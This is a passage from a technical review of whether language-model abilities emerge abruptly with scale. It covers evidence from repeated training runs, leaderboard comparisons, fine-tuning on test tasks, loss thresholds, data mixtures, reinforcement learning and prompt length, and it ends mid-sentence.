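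On the counting task, mean accuracy also fell over part of the range as four-layer models became wider, then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs (here, those above 50%) kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

### Minimum capacity

Zhao and colleagues define the minimum capacity for a task as the smallest model size at which at least one random seed can produce a successful training run. For addition, they put it at two heads per layer in models with six layers, and at three layers in models with eight heads per layer. Single-layer models trained to count all failed on sequences of length 60, however wide they were, even though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

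The two groups appeared suddenly at the minimum capacity, while the most common score jumped only at a larger size. Wei and colleagues' threshold is therefore real, but it may be at a much smaller size than their curves suggest. A curve with one model per size can't locate it. In the table above, one run in ten succeeds at size 1, so the minimum capacity is at or below that size, but such a curve is most likely to jump near size 3.

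Any estimate of minimum capacity depends on the number of runs and the sizes tested. If 200 runs all fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence), and if ten runs all fail, it could be as high as 26%. When the true chance is 10%, a researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Depth can only increase by whole layers, so part of the abrupt change between two and three layers may come from the lack of intermediate depths to test.

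### Partly retrained language models

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different random replacements.

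When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to produce a valid choice. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. At 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. All the 1.5B models had already reached that level at 10%.

The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous metric, the loss on MMLU answers. Zhao and colleagues tested for the split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, and found p < 0.001. A single-peaked distribution would produce so large a gap in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the 80 runs. Two models can therefore have similar pretraining loss but perform very differently on a particular task.

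This is weaker evidence about scale than the addition experiment. The cutoff for the "successful" group is the score for guessing, so much of what its members learned was how to answer a multiple-choice question. The 1.5B models also made five passes through their training data and the 0.5B models only two, so size was not the only difference. The 80 copies are not independent training runs, because they began with the same weights except in the replaced layers. The original models could already do the task, so the experiment measures how reliably they relearn it.

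An experiment on grammar avoids the last two problems because Zhao and colleagues trained the models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The task was to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, but the test sentences gave a different question under each rule. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

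Most three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models usually did better, but which rule they learned depended more on chance. Someone who trained only one model of each size, and happened to get a six-layer model that scored 0%, would have reported that the ability disappears with scale.

### Variation in full pretraining runs

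Researchers can study complete pretraining runs without paying for them, at least for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) released 45 new runs of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. With five existing runs, they provide ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training.

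*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether luck matters in ordinary pretraining, using what appear to be the same fifty runs. In one task, a series of numbers begins to repeat and the model must continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models with 160M parameters and all ten with 410M succeeded. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. The models that learned the task did so abruptly, at very different points in training, and the larger ones learned it earlier on average. Some of the models that failed might therefore have succeeded with more training, so the chance of success at a given number of parameters also depends on the amount of training data.

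Baherwani and colleagues scored each model on whether it gave the right token the highest probability on a single prompt. This test is strict, but the probability of the right token also rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. They traced the rise to attention. When they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the ability. On an artificial task where they knew the right pattern in advance, nudging a small transformer towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate. It seems that a model has to learn to find the few earlier tokens that matter, and that in some runs it learns this late or not at all.

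On standard benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy varied little across seeds at each model size. Only two of the fifty runs were exceptions, both at 410M, and both had spikes in loss during training. On individual questions, models that differed only in their seed agreed moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a test has four options and models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Models with similar average accuracy can therefore differ considerably in which questions they get right.

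Results at other sizes and on other tests also vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens, in which benchmark accuracy differed greatly between seeds, even when the order of the data was the same. The exceptions were perplexity and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examined when models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Across three seeds in each of six settings, the standard deviation of that time was only about 2% to 16%. Luck may matter for a new task even if it didn't for an old one, so it makes sense to run a few seeds on the new task before deciding how many are necessary.

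### Comparing many published models

A researcher who can't train models can compare the ones that others have published. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, took scores for 1,186 models with 0.01B to 180B parameters from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tests all its models in the same way. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an equation of this form:

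log(score) = f(log parameters) + architecture offset + error

Here f is a smooth curve shared by all models. The offset is a random effect that raises or lowers the whole curve for each architecture, such as Llama or GPT-2. The fitting procedure treats these offsets as draws from a normal distribution, which prevents an architecture with few models from getting an extreme offset on weak evidence.

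Sun and colleagues report that none of the six curves had the long flat stretch and sudden climb of an emergent ability. On GSM8K and on Winogrande, which tests whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, the score rose almost in a straight line. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the score fell, then rose, but finished below where it started. A similar analysis of a much smaller set of 65 models gave broadly consistent results.

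With so many models, one lucky training run has little effect on the curve. The result is good evidence against a universal threshold, a size at which language models in general acquire an ability. It is much weaker evidence against jumps within a model family, because pooling families that jump at different sizes can produce a gradual slope.

Suppose accuracy jumps from 25% to 75% in each of five model families, at 3B, 6B, 12B, 24B and 48B parameters respectively. If each family has models of 2B, 4B, 8B, 16B, 32B and 64B, the average accuracy at those sizes is 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75%. With model size on a logarithmic axis, these averages form a straight line, although every family jumped. An architecture offset doesn't solve the problem, because it moves a family's curve up or down, while the families differ in the size at which they jump. Even if all five jumped at the same size, a smooth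 f would tend to make the jump look more gradual.

Pooling can also create a jump. If most of the large models on a leaderboard come from a developer with better training data, scores will rise sharply at the size where that developer's models begin.

The 1,186 models are also less varied than their number suggests. Llama models made up 54% of them, and 63% were fine-tuned, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further. A fifth had between 6.53B and 6.65B parameters, so many of these were probably versions of the same few base models. Versions of one base model share a pretraining run and therefore its random variation. Only about 2% of the models, roughly two dozen, were in the leaderboard's bracket from 35B to 80B, so there are few data in the range where GPT-3's addition score rose from 8% to 80%. Sun and colleagues rescaled the scores to allow for the unequal numbers of models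 per architecture and got similar curves, but rescaling doesn't add data at sizes where there are few models. They also note that MMLU scores did not rise until about 1.3B parameters, which looks rather like the flat start that they say is absent.

In a further analysis, they fitted a separate curve for each type of training. Fitting one for each model family would test emergence better, if each family has enough model sizes. A researcher with only four or five sizes per family can still plot each family as its own line and compare where the lines turn upwards.

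### When there is only one large model

A single training run gives very little information about the chance of success. After one success, the true chance could be anything above 5%, and after one failure, anything below 95%. One success still proves that the model is large enough for the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it is too small.

When the budget is limited, it is usually best to repeat the training runs of the small models. If even one of these runs produces a model that succeeds reliably on fresh questions, the ability doesn't require the large size. If none of 30 runs with 1B parameters succeeds, the chance of success at that size is below about 10%. If some runs do succeed, the researcher should follow Zhao and colleagues and forecast the chance of success separately from the score of a successful run. Researchers can use the PolyPythias runs for this at sizes up to 410M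 parameters. Another team has trained ten Llama-2-7B models from different seeds, but its checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues wrote their paper.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that some behaviours switch back and forth during a single run, even under a continuous metric, while scores on common benchmarks stay steady. Testing the last several checkpoints of the large model can show whether its final score depended on when training stopped. If the ability is present in all of them, it wasn't due to a lucky stopping point. This test can't show what another seed would have produced, because all the checkpoints come from the same starting weights.

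Suppose a 70B model solves a task and 30 runs at 1B all fail. A researcher can report that this 70B model has the ability and that models trained by the same recipe at 1B rarely or never have it. To claim that the ability emerges at 70B, they would need repeated runs at the sizes in between.

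## Separating the effect of training from the effect of size

Repeating a training run helps only if the recipe stays the same, and published models of different sizes rarely share a recipe. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists the number of training tokens for 56 models. Alibaba trained the 4B version of Qwen 1.5 on 2.4 trillion tokens and the 7B version on 4 trillion. In its next family, Qwen2, it used the most data for the smallest model, training the 0.5B version on 12 trillion tokens and the 7B version on 7 trillion. A scaling curve through either family therefore mixes the effects of parameters and data. Developers often publish token counts but seldom the text itself, and changing which text a model is trained on can matter more than changing the amount.

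### Practising for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" to mean applying any knowledge about a test while training a model. For example, Alibaba mixed instruction data into Qwen's pretraining text, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores.

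Training on the test task differs from training on leaked test data because it does not require any questions from the test. A model that has practised on 100,000 other four-option questions has trained on the task, whereas one that has read an MMLU question with its answer has seen leaked data. Researchers agree that leaks are errors, while training on the task is legitimate and probably unavoidable.

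Either one can look like an effect of size. *The Contamination Paradox*, a study of leaks, attributes memorisation of a test to the model's number of parameters and to how much memorising lowers its training loss. If the same test leaks into the training data of every model in a family, the larger models may score higher because they remember more of it. Outsiders can seldom check for such leaks. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties lack the training data to compute them.

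Nobody can remove the task training a finished model has already had, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add more by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical examples (200 million tokens). If this brings every model to the point where more task training would not help, earlier differences in task training should stop mattering.

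The 56 models are base models, meaning that their developers report no fine-tuning, and have between 70M and 70B parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention the practices above, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − log c) + θN + error

r is the accuracy of guessing, C is pretraining computation, and c is the threshold at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap in accuracy between newer and older models with the same computation.

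| Benchmark | Gap before the shared fine-tuning (points) | Size of the gap after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest of a set of mathematics problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

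Every gap was statistically significant before fine-tuning, but afterwards only those on MMLU Pro and MATH were. The gap on MMLU Pro probably remained because most of the practice questions had four options. Deleting six wrong options from each test question reduced that gap to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. The practice data evidently has to match the test's format fairly closely.

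Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After another round of fine-tuning for both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 on each test. In the other experiment, the researchers changed the question format on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual "cloze" format, the prompt omits the options, and the scorer checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format. When the prompt listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaked questions are an unlikely cause of the newer models' lead.

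### What happens to the thresholds

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested only the older models, at intervals during fine-tuning. The MMLU threshold moved steadily towards smaller models. The last column below gives the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of computation.

| Practice examples | MMLU threshold (training operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
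|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K it fell by a factor of 17 after 320,000 examples, and the straight line fitted less well (0.86). The metric was accuracy throughout, so the drops did not come from a change in scoring.

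The researchers describe this as emergence gradually disappearing, but it may be safer to say that the threshold moves. Only two of the older models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, used less computation than the final MMLU threshold, and two models can't show whether performance stays flat below it. The experiment does show that the MMLU threshold of 10²² operations depends on how much practice the models had as much as on their scale.

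### Whether fine-tuning reveals the ability or teaches it

One objection is that a small model that passes the test after training on 600,000 mathematical examples may have learned the ability from those examples. If so, the original curve was accurate, because the model lacked the ability before that training.

For MMLU the objection is fairly weak. In the cloze format, without fine-tuning, newer models led older ones by only 0.8 points, so the older models knew about as much but were worse at answering lettered questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tracks when models learn facts during pretraining, gives independent evidence that format matters this much. Models became competent at completing a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000.

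For GSM8K the objection is much stronger, because no change of format can separate knowing how to solve a word problem from solving it. The 86M-parameter arithmetic model described earlier learned its skill from 90,000 worked solutions with no pretraining, so a course several times as long could plausibly teach a good deal. Larger models still scored higher after the course, so scale continued to matter. But the adjusted threshold is the scale at which a model can acquire the ability from this particular course, whereas the 2022 definition concerns the scale at which a model already has it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the adjusted curves as scaling laws for specialist models.

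A researcher can estimate how much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from the content of the training material. To do this, they fine-tune a second copy of the model on material with the same format but none of the content. For a four-option biology test, this could be questions about short invented passages that contain their own answers. Suppose a model scores 25% before fine-tuning, 45% after fine-tuning on the format-only material, and 50% after fine-tuning on biology questions. Then 20 of the 25 points came from learning the format. As a further control, the researcher can train a newly initialized network with the same architecture on only the biology questions. If it also reaches 50%, those questions are enough to produce that score without pretraining.

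### Loss in place of size

Fine-tuning accounts for what a model has practised, but not for how long it has trained. A small model trained on a lot of text may predict text as well as a large model trained on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether such models also have the same abilities. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same text, tokenization and network design for each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve tasks in English and Chinese.

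Plotted against pretraining loss, the three models' scores on each task fell on one curve. Once a checkpoint's loss was known, knowing its size did almost nothing to help predict its score. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

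Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their definition can be converted into a threshold in parameters. For a fixed number of training tokens, they take loss to follow

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is. If the ability appears when loss falls below η, it appears at

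N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose N₀ is 1B, α is 0.3 and η is 2.2. If L∞ is 1.6, the threshold is 0.6^(−3.33) billion, or about 5.5B parameters. If more training data lowers L∞ to 1.4, the threshold falls to 2.1B, although the loss at which the ability appears hasn't changed. This would help explain why the parameter thresholds of 2022 went out of date so quickly.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence for the shared curves. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, from 300M to 6B parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. Their results supported the shared curves on the eight easier tasks, but all 28 scored close to chance on the four hard ones. The evidence that scores on the hard tasks rise once loss falls below 2.2 therefore comes from three training runs. Published results for Meta's first LLaMA models mostly agree with the shared-curve finding, except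 that LLaMA 65B did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.2 per token with tokens that average four characters, and another has a loss of 1.8 with tokens that average three. Their losses per character are 0.55 and 0.60, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor. The 2.2 found here and the 2.1 reported earlier for another family are therefore not necessarily the same threshold. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public text and correcting for the tokenizer.

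### Equal loss with different abilities

Even a shared text and tokenizer may not be enough. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on Basque, a language that barely appeared in its original training data. They trained one copy only on Basque and another on a mixture in which 20% of the tokens were English. They then tested both on multiple-choice questions in Basque and on Copain, which measures in-context learning without using any language. A Copain prompt contains a few solved lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85", and the model has to infer that the task is to pick the largest number.

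| Model and further training | Perplexity on Basque text | Basque tests (% correct) | Copain (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, none | 13.66 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2 | 29.4 |

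The comparison is cleaner at 13B, where the model trained only on Basque predicted Basque text very slightly better than the one also trained on English, but scored seven points lower on the tests. It had learned the language but lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples. In the 7B model trained only on Basque, that ability dropped to almost nothing within the first few steps and only partly recovered. The 7B model's score on the Basque tests jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when English was included, but never made a similar jump without it. The two loss curves did not show this difference.

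Du and colleagues claimed that loss predicts ability for a fixed body of training text, so the Basque result does not contradict their claim. But it undermines their suggested remedy, because a shared test text failed to distinguish two models trained on different mixtures. Elhady and colleagues got an earlier signal by measuring perplexity on the answers in the test prompts. When English was left out of training, this perplexity rose sharply at the very beginning, long before accuracy diverged. The effect also varies with the starting model, and for Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out English lowered scores on the Basque tests by less than one point.

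### Thresholds in the data mixture

The simplest way to hold training constant is to train every size on the same tokens in the same proportions. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* and found that where the threshold fell still depended on the data. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They tested whether a model could exactly complete a sentence about one of these people.

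With 320,000 biographies and a fixed mixture, accuracy stayed near zero for models up to a certain size, then climbed quickly to over 60% across the range from 14M to 410M parameters. A larger share of biographies lowered this threshold size. There was also a threshold when model size was fixed and the mixture varied. A 70M model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of its training text or less, and began to improve once they exceeded 30%. A 410M model with four times as many biographies to learn had near-zero accuracy when their share was 30% and reached 80% accuracy when it was 40%.

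More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70M model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still scored near zero. The jumps also appeared in loss, so the exact-match metric did not cause them.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by competition for limited capacity. A model that minimises its average loss should use each additional unit of capacity wherever it lowers that loss most. Suppose a unit used for biographies lowers the loss on them by 1, and a unit used for web text lowers the loss there by 100M/N, where N is the number of parameters. The second figure shrinks as N grows because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. If biographies make up 20% of the text, learning them lowers the average loss more when 0.2 × 1 exceeds 0.8 × 100M/N, which happens above 400M parameters. At 40%,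 the threshold falls to 150M. Below those sizes, the model minimises its average loss by using no capacity for the biographies, however often they appear.

Size and data mixture interact statistically, so no single number describes the effect of size. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same mixture can show that size matters for that mixture, but not that a small model is incapable of the task, because a larger share of relevant text might have been enough. The biographies are artificial, and their shares far exceed those of most real sources (Wikipedia makes up under 0.1% of the tokens in one recent model's pretraining data). But Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in a task of calculating the slope of a line, and confirmed on facts from Wikipedia that the critical share follows a power law in model size.

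To apply this to GPT-3's addition scores, one could retrain the 6B model on text with more arithmetic. If it then added as well as the 175B model, the original jump would have reflected how rare arithmetic was in the training data, combined with how much capacity a model needs before it learns rare material.

### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

Post-training also differs between models, and it can have the same effect as a good prompt. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only slightly better than guessing without solved examples in the prompt, except on two tasks: a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most supposed emergent abilities are in-context learning, and that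 instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

Berti and colleagues object that later models have made the study out of date, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K and o3's 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores show that language models are not limited to what they could do in 2023. They are much weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, because the later models differ from the earlier ones in size, data, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning all at once. To test Lu and colleagues' explanation on a current model, a researcher would also need its base version.

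The comparison then has four cells, with the base model and its instruction-tuned version each tested with and without examples. Suppose the base model scores 5% without examples and 40% with them, and the tuned model scores 38% without. If the tuned model scores 42% with examples, tuning adds 33 points when there are no examples and only 2 when there are, so it has mostly replaced the examples. If the tuned model instead scores 70% with examples, tuning adds 30 points even to a well-prompted model, and in-context learning from those examples can't account for the gain.

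Leaderboards can't substitute for this, because pooling models can hide what tuning did to any one of them, just as it can hide jumps within a family. Berti and colleagues report an analysis of the 1,186 leaderboard models discussed earlier and a second set of 4,569. Pretrained and post-trained models differed significantly, but models with different kinds of post-training did not differ significantly from each other.

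### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has contributed to many recent models' scores in mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more probable. This training could give the model a new ability or make it succeed regularly at something it previously managed once in a hundred attempts.

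Testing one attempt per problem can't tell these apart. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With n attempts at a problem, of which c are right, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One success in four attempts gives a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

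The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can change which model scores higher. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the base model averages over 99% and the trained model 50%.

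Yue and colleagues found this crossing in nearly everything they tried. On mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 32B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then scored higher. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Results were similar for programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models in those tests had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

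A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass a whole set of tests. Sampling more randomly from the trained models helped a little, but they remained behind, so their less varied output explains only part of their disadvantage.

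The claim that the base model sets an upper limit is harder to establish. If 256 attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 1.2% (with 95% confidence), so "unsolvable" means only that the problem was not solved in that many attempts. The claim also depends on what counts as having an ability. Someone who needs a right answer the first time has little use for a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts. Under the 2022 definition, which usually relies on one answer per question, reinforcement learning can make an ability appear.

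Reinforcement learning might create a threshold in model size. Yue and colleagues' training runs sampled eight solutions per problem. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts would find a correct solution to fewer than 1% of problems, leaving little to reinforce, while a model that succeeds on 10% would find one for 57%. A smooth rise in the base models' success could therefore become a sharp difference after identical reinforcement learning. Comparing the base models at large k, with many samples per problem, would reveal the smooth rise.

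Distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7B Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as k increased. The student had gained some of the benefit of the teacher's size through the data, so a distilled model is poor evidence of what small models can learn from ordinary text.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent method that improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a training procedure that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.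 Because the teacher supplies new information, the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could do so alone.

### Which models to compare

| Question | Models to compare | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does size matter under one recipe? | Several sizes with the same tokens, mixture and design | The threshold may move with another mixture |
| Does size matter beyond its effect on loss? | A small model after long training and a large one after short training, at equal loss on the same text | Average loss may miss the relevant skill |
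| Is one family better, or only more practised? | Both families, before and after the same fine-tuning | The fine-tuning may teach the ability |
| Did fine-tuning teach the ability or the format? | Two copies of one model, one tuned on the task and one on its format alone | Format and content may be hard to separate |
| Does a small model lack capacity or relevant text? | Copies of the small model trained with different shares of task text | More task text leaves less room for other text |
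| Did instruction tuning add anything that examples don't? | The base and tuned versions, each with and without examples | Better examples might help the base model more |
| Did reinforcement learning add an ability or reliability? | The versions before and after it, at one attempt and at hundreds | A success rate too low to detect looks like zero |
| Did the test leak? | The same model on the public questions and on new ones of equal difficulty | Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee |

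## Controlling for the length and content of the prompt

Two models with the same training can still get different scores because of what the researcher puts around the question. Instructions, solved examples and reference texts make a prompt more informative, but they also make it longer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, points out that few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as zero-shot prompts for the same tasks. A longer prompt can differ from a shorter one in three ways:

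- Information: it may contain facts, hints or a sample of the expected answer format.
- Distance: it may put more tokens between the question and the facts needed to answer it.
- Computation: a transformer does a fixed amount of processing at every token, so extra tokens mean extra processing before the answer begins.

Comparing one short prompt with one long prompt gives only the sum of these effects, which may have opposite signs.

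### Long prompts with easily found facts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length alone. They split each problem into the facts and the question, inserted unrelated essays between the two, and checked that the model could still repeat both parts word for word. Accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85%, depending on the model and task. Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, about as many as in their short form, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower.

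This shows that the model could still find the facts, but it doesn't prove that the model used them, because it recited the facts and solved the problem in separate runs. A model may copy a passage correctly when asked to and still overlook it while working on a problem.

Accuracy fell less when blank spaces replaced the essays, but with 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7 points on every task. Another test put the spaces first and the facts right next to the question, so that adding spaces didn't increase the distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

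Larger commercial models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. (The results for Claude are unreliable, since the paper prints the same row of figures for two different tasks.)

This difference between models could make an ability look emergent when it isn't. One task was to add three variables from a list of fifty. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97% and GPT-4o 100%. Adding 30,000 spaces to the prompt roughly halved Llama's score and left GPT-4o's unchanged. A researcher who used only the long prompt might conclude that the smaller model was bad at adding three numbers.

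An earlier experiment found that accuracy fell at much shorter prompt lengths. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) asked true-or-false questions that required combining two facts. As the prompt grew to 3,000 tokens, the average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. It fell even when the added text was only more copies of the two facts. Passages from books reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from similar problems did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Bad reasoning doesn't explain all of the loss, because models sometimes gave no answer, which counted as wrong.

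### What masked padding measures

Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. A mask sets the weights on chosen tokens to zero, so those tokens don't affect the output. Du, Tian and colleagues masked all the padding but still counted its positions. The model could then use only the text in the short prompt, but the question was up to 30,000 positions after the facts.

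| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short prompt (%) | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, short prompt (%) | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Invisible padding can't distract the model or contribute any computation, so it changes only the distance between the visible parts of the prompt. The researchers concluded that length alone harms performance.

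Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that such a gap never occurs in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when the padding was visible and neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). When Liu masked the same padding, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%, so the mask caused almost all of the loss, not the length.

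For tasks that require reasoning, the matter is still open. Masking also took 11 to 18 points off MMLU scores in Liu's tests, but Liu tried visible padding on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Padding | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Blank spaces, visible | 36.0 |

Blank spaces did by far the most harm, although Du, Tian and colleagues had chosen them as the least distracting padding. Spaces may have done so much harm because thousands in a row are rare in ordinary text, so the results with them could overstate the effect of length. The choice of padding can also make useless text appear to help a great deal. If a researcher had added a useless reference text to these questions and the model had still scored 59%, the text would appear to add 23 points compared with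 spaces, but less than 2 points compared with neutral text.

The formula for attention suggests why content can matter more than length. If the relevant fact has a score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the fact's share of attention is

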